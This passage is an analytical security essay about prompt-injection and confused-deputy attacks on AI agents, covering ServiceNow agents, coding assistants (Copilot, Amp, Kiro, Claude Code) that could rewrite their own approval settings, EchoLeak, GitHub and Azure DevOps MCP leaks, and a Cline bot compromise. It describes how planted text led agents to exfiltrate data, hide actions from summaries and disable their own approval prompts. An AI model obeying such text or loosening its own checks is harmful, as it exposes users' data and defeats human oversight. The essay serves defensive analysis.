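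Costello tested these defaults from an ordinary employee's account, which could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. Costello used it to write a ticket containing hidden instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent could only read and summarise tickets, but it followed the instructions and got Record Management to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the employee's ticket, where the employee could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents made an attacker's account an administrator or sent data out by email.

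The agents were confused deputies because an ordinary employee was directing their use of the administrator's access. News reports often describe the recruited agents as more powerful. They had more powerful tools but no higher permissions, since both agents ran with the administrator's access. Giving the categorising agent no tool for changing records offered little protection once it could call on an agent that had one, though a customer might have thought this restriction made it safe.

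An approval prompt would have helped more here than against the impostor. The attack worked only when the tools ran autonomously. Under supervision, a real administrator who had asked for a ticket to be categorised would have seen a request to copy one ticket into another, and might well have refused. AppOmni therefore recommended supervision for powerful tools, as well as separate teams for agents with different jobs.

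ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. CyberScoop also reports that the company confirmed the behaviour was a deliberate design choice. Costello didn't dispute this, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

ServiceNow's reply is partly fair, because it advertises teams of agents, and agents can't cooperate if they can't find each other. But it's hard to believe that ServiceNow intended the author of a ticket to direct an administrator's agents. Calling the behaviour intended also left customers to learn about the settings and change them. Costello's test doesn't show how often the attack would succeed, because AppOmni published no success rate and used models from 2025. The AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's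 agents that could fill this gap.

ServiceNow has since tightened some of its defaults. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, announced that anyone building an agent in its design tool must now set which roles can use it. In a later release, new instances block access to any agent that has no access rule of its own. Customers who upgrade an existing instance get this protection only if they opt in, so the organisations that adopted agents earliest may still have the more permissive setting. The rules also control only who can start an agent, so they would not have blocked Costello's ticket test, in which an authorised administrator started it.

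## Coding assistants that could switch off their own approval prompts

ServiceNow's approval prompt did not stop an impostor, because the impostor could answer it. Coding assistants instead ask the programmer at the keyboard for approval, but in the summer of 2025 security researchers found that several of these assistants could edit the settings that required them to ask. Text in a web page or source file could lead such an assistant to turn off its approval prompts and then run an outsider's commands on the programmer's computer.

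### Why assistants ask first

A coding assistant reads and edits files and runs commands, for example to install a library or test a program. These commands normally run with the programmer's own access, so a harmful one can delete work, read saved passwords or send company code to a stranger. The assistant also reads a lot of text written by outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection.

Vendors put approval prompts in front of risky tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, at first asked by default before every file change and command. GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor VS Code asked less often. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, it always needed confirmation to install an extension or use a tool from an outside MCP server, but it could read files without asking because constant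 prompts would be tedious. GitHub describes the confirmations as the primary defence against prompt injection and the model's own errors.

Most of these products let programmers reduce the number of prompts. A programmer can list commands that may run without approval (an allowlist) or turn on a mode that skips every prompt, often called "YOLO mode". The product usually saves this choice in an ordinary text file. Some products keep the file in the programmer's home folder. Others keep it in the project folder, where a team can share it and where the assistant does most of its editing.

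### The Copilot flaw

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the Copilot flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-53773, to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. According to the blog's post *GitHub Copilot*, the assistant could create and change files in the project folder without approval. VS Code showed each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but only after saving the change to disk. GitHub acknowledges that the "keep" button did nothing.

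A setting in a file in the project folder could turn off all of Copilot's confirmations. The setting was experimental but worked in a standard copy of VS Code. Copilot could add it without asking, and VS Code applied it immediately, so Copilot could then run commands and browse the web without approval. Rehberger put instructions in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot then opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker could have run any program.

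The general fault is that the restricted program could edit its own restrictions. It needed approval to run commands, but not to edit the one file that would let it run any command. Hardy's compiler also had overly broad write access, but Tymshare lost only one file, whereas Copilot gained every permission that had required approval.

Blocking this one setting would not have been enough. Rehberger pointed out that the project folder can also contain tasks for the editor to run, a list of MCP servers for it to start, and the settings of other assistants. Programmers often use several assistants on the same project, so one could loosen another's rules.

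GitHub had also found the underlying weakness. In a test dated late May 2025, one of its researchers got Copilot to change the user's VS Code settings, which control how the editor starts an MCP server, and a calculator opened before the researcher could review the edit. This fits Microsoft's reply to Rehberger that the company was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have discovered it independently. The published accounts describe demonstrations and mention no victims, but an attacker could probably have found the flaw without much difficulty, since so many people found it within months.

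GitHub's researcher found that the models often ignored the planted text at first, but GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could all be misled. Newer models resist such text better. However, the fault doesn't require an attacker, because a model that meets an approval prompt during a task could change the setting to finish it. Rehberger expects agents to start doing this on their own after reading the documentation for the products they run in.

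### Microsoft's and GitHub's repairs

Microsoft fixed the reported flaw in its August 2025 security release. VS Code also stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder without confirmation. The version that GitHub (2025) announced on 12 September added a more general guard by making Copilot ask before changing certain sensitive files. VS Code's release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), explain that an accidental or malicious change to a configuration file could immediately affect the user's machine.

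The guard had gaps, and on 11 November the VS Code team published two advisories about them. VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025, GHSA-pv7g-9595-vx6g) reports that Copilot could get past the guard with certain paths, or written file locations. The fix validates every path that the model gives to an editing tool. Microsoft's record of the flaw, CVE-2025-62449, classes it as path traversal, a long-known kind of bug in which an unusual way of writing a location defeats a check on it.

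The other advisory, GHSA-fvj9-444r-2v75, has the same title and covers the guard's failure to protect newly created files the way it protected existing ones. This was a large gap, because a project may have no settings file until somebody creates one. Rehberger's account of the original flaw had mentioned that Copilot would create the file if it was missing, so a test that followed his account closely in a project without the file should have exposed the gap.

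The team rated the new-file flaw high and the path flaw moderate, mainly because it scored the first as open to a remote attacker with no access and the second as requiring a local attacker with some access. Both flaws let planted text change the same sensitive files, so the ratings may differ more because of how the team filled in the scoring form than because one flaw is more dangerous.

Microsoft recorded another bypass of the same protections, CVE-2025-62453. stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) lists a path-checking flaw from June 2026, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) followed in August. The public entries do not identify the security feature involved, so it is unclear whether these are further failures of the guard on sensitive files.

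In June 2026 GitHub let companies forbid VS Code and Copilot's command-line version from skipping approval prompts automatically, a control that doesn't depend on recognising sensitive files. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, a company's administrators keep the rule in the company's own repository, and Copilot applies it to every user on the company's licence. Rewriting a project's settings to turn the prompts off would presumably have no effect. But individual programmers don't get this protection, and it closes only one of the routes Rehberger described. A hostile MCP server could still start if the assistant added one to the settings.

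### The same fault in Amp and Kiro

Storing settings outside the project folder didn't protect users of Amp, a coding assistant from Sourcegraph. Amp kept its allowlist in the user's own VS Code settings, which Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* calls a good approach in general because most assistants can only work inside the project. But Amp could write outside the project without approval, so it could add commands to its own allowlist or set up a new MCP server, which started immediately. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of hearing about it.

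AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released its coding editor Kiro on 15 July 2025, and Rehberger reported a similar flaw in it the same day. Kiro kept its allowlist in the project folder and could edit it freely. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Rehberger recommends that Kiro ask the user before saving any file and that AWS move the allowlist into the user's profile. AWS had fixed the reported flaws by 5 August, without issuing a CVE number.

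In February 2026 two teams found files that AWS had left unprotected. The security firm Cymulate reported that Kiro could write to the file of tasks that the editor runs automatically when someone opens a project. Rehberger had identified the same file as a danger in Copilot in August 2025, and Kiro is built on VS Code's foundation. AWS now requires explicit approval before Kiro changes such files. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591*, a bulletin dated 2 June 2026, tells users to upgrade to version 0.11.

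The other report concerned the file in the user's home folder that lists Kiro's MCP servers. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how hidden text on a web page got Kiro to add a server to the list, which Kiro then started. Kiro sometimes warned the user and asked for approval of the new configuration, but it loaded the configuration whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts. The test conditions somewhat favored the attacker, because the user had asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, though the user had approved only the fetch.

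Fishbein confirmed that version 0.11.130 fixed the problem. Rehberger had also shown Kiro adding a hostile MCP server in July 2025, so AWS may have protected the project's copy of the list and overlooked the one in the home folder.

Kiro 1.0 has a redesigned permission system. In the old system, according to Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*, a user who wanted to keep the agent away from a file had to set a rule for every tool that could read it, and missing one tool left a gap. VS Code's guard had a similar gap when it covered edits to existing files but not the creation of new ones. In Kiro's new system, one rule covers a kind of action, such as writing files, whichever tool performs it. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it, and Kiro supplies some built-in rules.

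Kiro now stores the rules outside the repository, much as Rehberger had suggested. Amp's flaw shows that this only works if the assistant can't write to the new location either. According to its security documentation, Kiro requires explicit approval for writes to protected paths in both working modes. To protect the rules, those paths would need to include the location where they are stored.

### How often people say yes

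All of these fixes either lead to an approval prompt or make an existing one harder to bypass, so they help only to the extent that people read the prompts and refuse bad requests.

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), it reported a rate of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, which is less likely with a routine command.

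Anthropic's experiment is more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the assistant and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were working on somebody else's project with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers may do better on their own machines. Those conditions were the same throughout each session, however, so they are less likely to explain the decline. Anthropic also had a product to promote with the result.

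In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so products shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

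Besides tiring users, many prompts give them little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them and automatic approval in 80. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

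According to Anthropic's own data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Prompting too often can therefore lead many users to bypass the prompts entirely.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate classifier model decides whether a tool call may run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported the first release in March 2026, for Team plans only. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

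The classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed tool calls. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations so that the assistant can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the tool results, because an outsider's instructions would normally arrive there. A quick first check passes most actions, and the classifier reasons at more length about the rest. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

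Claude Code's classifier should block, among other things, changes to the agent's own permission settings, which was the fault in Copilot, Amp and Kiro. But edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, because programmers can review them later and the extra check would slow routine work. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption in a version from October. Copilot's flaw began with an unchecked edit inside the project folder, so Claude Code needs another defence there. One is that a project's own settings file can't turn on the bypass mode (Utevsky, *SymJack*, 2026), so an assistant could add the line to that file, but it would have no effect.

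In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because another model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

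The classifier also makes mistakes. In March it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user authorised. Usually it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The safety organisation Apollo Research later tested it with attacks designed to defeat it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This result is mostly due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without the classifier.

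Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review every action, and it still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. On the evidence so far, only a small minority of users review that carefully, and auto mode is probably safer for most.

### GitHub's case for keeping the question

A GitHub researcher argued in 2025 that people still needed to watch what models did and confirm sensitive actions, because prompt injection worked on even the best models of the time. Better models might eventually need fewer confirmations. GitHub also recommended running the assistant's tools in a sandbox.

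The models in that argument are now more than a year old, and the injection results for newer ones weaken it. It still partly holds because a person knows things that a classifier can't see, such as whether a colleague is using the database that the assistant is about to delete. Anthropic's classifier made most of its errors on this kind of question about consent. Prompts may be most useful for the few actions where the user has such knowledge and can't easily undo the result. Salerno and colleagues recommend something close to this, with prompts that make consequential actions easier to review and show clearly whether the user can reverse them.

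### Who is responsible for a trusted folder

VS Code's Workspace Trust feature lets a user open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode where tasks don't run automatically. Other coding tools similarly prompt users to choose whether to trust a folder when they open it. Several vendors have argued that a user who chooses to trust a folder accepts responsibility for its contents, and have declined to treat some reported problems as security flaws.

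The security firm Tenable found that a file with a specially written name could make Copilot Chat follow instructions inside the file. Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this matched the intended design of Workspace Trust and was not a vulnerability. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* acknowledges that some of the actions needed approval, but points out that users may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them.

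In May 2026 Utevsky described a project that made coding assistants display a misleading prompt. The user appeared to be approving a copy of a harmless video file, but the copy overwrote the assistant's configuration. Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope, partly on the grounds that users who trust a folder are responsible for its contents. Google replied that users who approved the prompt were in effect attacking themselves. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, declined the report as a duplicate. A few weeks after rejecting the report, Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompt to show the file's real destination.

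Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber told vendors that several assistants on Windows could run a hostile program planted in the project folder, and got similarly mixed responses (*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, 2026). OpenAI closed the report, reasoning that an attacker who could replace the program remotely must already have access to the computer. GitHub paid a reward but rated the problem low severity and did not promise a fix. Google accepted the report as valid but had not released a patch when the article appeared. BeyondMachines found that, after an earlier round of reports about AI coding tools in December 2025, many vendors had issued patches, while Anthropic had responded for Claude Code with warnings and documentation.

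The vendors' argument has some merit, because software projects have always contained scripts that can do anything once somebody runs them, and no editor can make a hostile project safe to run. The assistant is hardly to blame if a programmer downloads malware, trusts it and runs it.

The user decides once whether to trust a folder, but an outsider's text can arrive at any time afterwards, as Kalendarov and colleagues argue. In Fishbein's test the hostile text came from a web page, and in GitHub's own tests it came from a bug report. Neither was in the folder when the user trusted it. VS Code's restricted mode also disables Copilot Chat, so somebody who wants the assistant's help in judging an unfamiliar project has to trust the project first.

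Trusting a folder is a reasonable basis for running the code already in it, but a poor one for letting an assistant rewrite its own permissions later. Microsoft and AWS have accepted this in practice, since their products now ask the user before an assistant changes sensitive files, even in a trusted project.

How a vendor classifies a report also affects what its customers find out. AWS gave the flaw Cymulate reported a CVE number and a public bulletin but decided not to give a number to the one Fishbein reported, although both let an outsider run commands on a programmer's computer. Many companies use CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent and could easily have missed the second flaw.

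## Assistants that acted on outsiders' text with a user's access

An assistant that already has broad access can do harm without changing any of its settings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, and coding assistants connected to GitHub and Azure DevOps, to follow an outsider's instructions using the user's own access. Nobody stole a password; as with Hardy's compiler, the systems holding the data correctly accepted a valid credential.

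### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches what the employee can read, including email, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its answer. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

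Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could use its Copilot assistant to steal data. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The researchers sent an email that contained instructions for Copilot but looked like a long staff guide to topics such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

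Microsoft had several protections against this, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier that screens for prompt injection missed the email because its instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI. Copilot removes outside links and images from its answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from an approved list of addresses, but a Teams service on that list would contact an outside server on request. Copilot normally cites its sources, but it followed an instruction in the email not to cite that email.

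All of these protections either screened text or blocked routes for data to leave. Microsoft had no authorisation check to limit what a stranger's email could make Copilot do with the company's own files.

Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but that is a small obstacle because people use Copilot for routine work.

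Accounts differ on how much an attacker could take. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes an email that could make Copilot open internal files and send out their contents. Ravia says the leak was limited to what was in the model's context, such as earlier messages in the chat, passages that Copilot had retrieved and the user's name. Ravia's team ran the test, so the narrower description is probably safer to rely on. By that description, Copilot could read everything the employee could, but what a single leak exposed depended on what the employee had been asking about.

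The case study also calls EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection for actual data theft from a production system. This claim is too strong, because Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or could take only very limited data.

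Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published an advisory in June as CVE-2025-32711. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both described an attack that needed no account and no action by the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the two records. It is unclear whether Microsoft only blocked the routes by which data could leave or also limited what outside email can influence.

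### A public issue and a private repository

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and can be public or private. Outsiders can usually file issues, such as bug reports or suggestions, in a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant read issues and code and propose changes through the account of the developer who connected it.

On 26 May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) that a GitHub issue could lead an assistant to expose private information. In the test, a user of Claude Desktop had a public repository and a private one. The researchers filed an issue in the public repository that looked like an admirer's suggestion for giving the repository's author more recognition. When the user asked the assistant to deal with the open issues, it followed the suggestion, read the private repository and put private information about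 the user into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it.

GitHub's server gave the assistant access to private code because the assistant was using the user's account, which had permission to see it. Nothing in the request to open the private repository showed that a stranger had prompted it. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the attack didn't rely on a bug in the server.

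The researchers said developers could avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many choose "always allow" (DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). The high approval rates in Anthropic's data make this suspicion reasonable. A developer who read the prompts would have had a fair chance of noticing the attack, because handling a public issue rarely requires opening an unrelated private repository.

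Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* called GitHub's MCP server an example of the "lethal trifecta", a combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out. Because the server had all three, a developer could be exposed to the full risk by connecting just one tool.

### Hidden text in a code review

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for managing software projects. To propose a code change, a programmer opens a pull request, which describes the change for a colleague to review. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps lets an assistant help with the review. The server also has tools for reading internal wiki pages and running pipelines, the automated jobs that build and release software.

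In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security showed that the assistant could receive text that the reviewer couldn't see. A pull request's description can contain comments that don't appear on the web page, but the MCP server passed them to the assistant with the rest of the text. Manifold researcher Francisco Rosales put instructions in such a comment, and the assistant followed them when a reviewer asked it to look at the change. It read a confidential wiki page in another project, which the attacker had no right to open, and posted the contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request.

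According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, the hidden text also told the assistant to approve the pull request, start a production release in the other project and leave all of this out of its summary, and it complied. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports only that the assistant accessed a pipeline in that project. If Secure.com's version is right, an attacker could have deployed software as well as read secrets.

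For this test, Manifold assumed the attacker had access to one project, like a contractor or an intruder using a junior employee's account. The sender of the EchoLeak email, by contrast, was a complete stranger. A reviewer is often more senior and can open many projects.

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily treat it as data. It used spotlighting in the tools that return wiki pages and pipeline output, but not in the tool that returns pull request descriptions. This omission was odd because Microsoft (2025) had published guidance on prompt injection through MCP more than a year earlier. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance on the same server from the UK's environment department, Defra, warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report.

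Microsoft acknowledged Manifold's report, but as of 22 July it had neither released a fix nor assigned a CVE number. It doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. It may have made one quietly, because adding spotlighting to one more tool should be a small change.

In August, Microsoft also released a hosted version of the server that developers don't have to install. It is unclear whether that version had the same gap. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reports that Claude Code couldn't connect to the hosted version at its release because Microsoft's identity service didn't support the ways such clients register. Manifold confirmed its attack with both Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, so at least the Claude Code test presumably used the version developers install themselves.

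### How much access each task needed

Each assistant had far more access than its task needed.

| Product | Who wrote the text | Whose credential the assistant used | What the credential covered | Narrower scope that would have contained the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anyone able to email the employee | The employee's | The employee's mail, files, internal sites and chats | No internal material in an answer that draws on outside email |
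| GitHub MCP server | Anyone able to file an issue in the public repository | The developer's | The developer's public and private repositories | The public repository only |
| Azure DevOps MCP server | A contributor to one project | The reviewer's | Every project open to the reviewer | The project under review only |

For GitHub and Azure DevOps, the narrower scope is an ordinary application of least privilege. An assistant that can open only the public repository cannot leak anything from the private one. Developers who work on several projects at once would have to switch credentials between them, which is somewhat inconvenient.

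Limiting the Azure DevOps assistant to one project would have protected the wiki page and the release pipeline. But it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from approving the attacker's pull request, which was in the project under review. To prevent that, the team would also have to remove the tool for voting on pull requests. *Invisible Ink* similarly recommends removing the tools for running pipelines, reading wikis and posting comments from any assistant that reviews code.

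Since at least October 2025, users of the installed server have been able to switch off groups of tools, which Microsoft calls domains. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps local MCP Server is generally available* presents domains as a way to stay under clients' limits on active tools. Defra's guidance treats them as a way to restrict what the AI can access, and switching some off would have helped here. But domains don't separate projects, so an assistant with only the repository tools might still read another project's code.

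Microsoft (2026) has also started adding labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" to the hosted server's tools, to help models use them safely. A client could use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. But a client that asked only before destructive actions would not have asked before the step that exposed the secrets in Manifold's test, because that step was reading a wiki page, which is a read-only action.

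Copilot is harder to restrict because people use it to combine material from different places. A salesperson might ask it to answer a client's email using the company's internal price list. A rule that keeps outside email and internal files apart would block the EchoLeak attack, but it would also block that request. This is essentially the rule David C relayed, which reduces an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text. Customers couldn't have applied it themselves because, as far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

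The alternative is to let the assistant read everything but restrict what it can send out. GitHub took a step in this direction in August 2025, when it began scanning its MCP server's tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub (2025)). The free scan should stop some of the most damaging leaks. But it looks for credentials, so it would probably have missed the personal information about the user that Invariant's test exposed.

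### A fault in the product or in the model

Invariant's researchers called the GitHub problem architectural, and DevClass reported that it had "no obvious fix". If the server's code works as GitHub intended, GitHub has no bug to fix. On this view, the weakness is that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, and every product built on that model shares it.

A model that ignored all instructions from outsiders would have stopped all three attacks without any change to the products. Filtering out such instructions is hard. The EchoLeak email, for example, consisted of instructions that a human resources department might send to staff, so a classifier strict enough to block it might also block real messages.

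But the products also had faults that engineers could find and fix without improving the model. Copilot's link filter missed some links, its approved list included a service that contacted outside servers, and Microsoft left spotlighting out of one Azure DevOps tool. More importantly, a product can limit the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. If an assistant can access only what the text's author could already see, a successful injection can't give that author any new information.

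Better models haven't removed the problem. EchoLeak worked on GPT-4, now very old, but Manifold's attack worked on two current coding products in the summer of 2026. Neither Underhill nor Secure.com reports which models those products were running or how many attempts failed, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

It therefore seems fair to attribute the injection to the model and most of the damage to the product. A vendor can't yet fully prevent injection, but it decides how much access the assistant has, or at least which limits its customers can set.

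Ravia proposed a more specific name for the fault, "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to the term "stack overflow", which names one kind of memory error and helped engineers develop a specific defence against it. The term is useful because it focuses on which data an instruction can reach, which a defender can check more easily than whether the wording is suspicious. However, Aim sells protection against scope violations, and Ravia doesn't explain how it works. It may be another classifier, with the same weakness as the one EchoLeak evaded.

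### Patching a prompt injection

Microsoft has treated some prompt injections as ordinary security flaws. In 2026 it published CVE-2026-21520, a flaw in Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents. Capsule Security had found that an outside attacker could put instructions in a SharePoint form, and an agent processing the form would send the attacker data. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported this on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. The public learned of it in April.

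Microsoft had already given CVE numbers to EchoLeak and to the Copilot flaw in VS Code in 2025. Capsule was therefore only partly right to call it "highly unusual" for an injection in an agent platform to get one (SC Media). But other vendors often haven't assigned them. Capsule found a comparable flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that received no number, although the researchers considered it critical (CSO Online (2026)). Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

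The same month, researchers showed that text in GitHub issues and pull requests could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub when they ran as automated jobs. securityv0's *The Incident* (2026) reports that all three vendors handled the problem as a product bug and none assigned it a vulnerability number.

Nik Kale, the engineer who wrote SC Media's commentary, argues that Microsoft's patch closed one path for stealing data but did not fix the underlying confused deputy problem. Later findings support this. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another injection flaw in Copilot, which the security firm Varonis had discovered. The instructions arrived through a specially written link instead of an email, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

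In an attack on ChatGPT called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the Deep Research agent. The agent found sensitive messages in the inbox and sent their contents to the attacker by visiting a web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so limiting which images a browser may load, as Microsoft did, would not have stopped it.

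Claw Times reports that Microsoft's patch for Copilot Studio didn't fully stop data from leaving. If so, the repair failed even on the path it was meant to close, which would be a more serious criticism than Kale's. But Claw Times is a weak source for this claim. It calls the patch four months old when its own dates put it at three, and Kale describes the path as closed.

The official classification also fits the flaw poorly. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) classifies it as command injection, meaning that a program failed to neutralise special characters or words before running a command. Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, quoted in redgem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, likewise uses the phrase "AI command injection". Programmers can usually prevent command injection completely, as they can the database attacks that David C contrasts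 with prompt injection, so the label may lead customers to trust the patch too much.

The patches and the numbers still have some use. Blocking a known way out forces an attacker to find a new one. The number gives customers a date and a description to compare with their own records, and it puts some pressure on the vendor to respond.

A CVE number is most useful when customers have to install an update themselves. EchoLeak got one even though Microsoft fixed it entirely on its own servers. The Azure DevOps flaw affected software that developers run on their own machines but, like the Kiro flaw that Fishbein reported, it had no CVE number when Manifold published it.

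Kale proposes a more general fix. The software around the model would make a signed record of the operation the user requested, and each tool would refuse any call that didn't match the record. This would probably have worked in Manifold's test, because a call that starts a production release doesn't match a request to review a pull request. It would have helped less against EchoLeak, where Copilot searched for an answer to the employee's question, as it should, and the data left in the answer itself. Something also has to translate the user's ordinary language into a list of permitted operations. If a model does that, it has to do so before reading any outside text.

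### Demonstrated exposure and known theft

The published evidence for EchoLeak and the GitHub and Azure DevOps attacks comes from researchers' tests, and none of the three has a known victim.

This is most reassuring for EchoLeak, because Microsoft runs the whole service and could search its own records. Ravia writes that Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected", but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports only that Microsoft knew of no exploitation. The weaker claim is safer, because a successful attack email would have looked like ordinary mail and Copilot would not have cited it.

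A theft like the one Invariant demonstrated through GitHub's server would have left private information in a public pull request, where the owner might well have noticed it. On Azure DevOps, the stolen text would have appeared in a comment on the pull request, but the logs would have shown a reviewer opening pages they were allowed to open. An investigator would have to notice that someone reviewing one project had read a wiki in another.

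Outsiders have at least tried similar methods. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen someone testing hidden comments on an AI bot that could read code and open pull requests. The bot handled issues in a copy of a major open-source documentation project. Microsoft believed the person was finding out which instructions worked before either disclosing or exploiting them, so this may have been another researcher. The attack on the coding assistant Cline went further, using text in a GitHub issue and ending in a tampered software release.

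## The Cline issue-sorting bot and the tampered software release

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding assistant that runs in code editors and on the command line. Anyone who installed it over the next eight hours also got a second AI agent they hadn't asked for. The publisher used a stolen credential. The thief had probably obtained it by writing instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, and a bot built on Claude followed them.

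### A bot with a shell

Cline is open source, and anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue in its repository. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a bot to give new issues a first response. The bot ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as testing code and publishing releases. Each new issue started a job on a temporary machine, where Claude Opus 4.5 read the issue and determined how to handle it.

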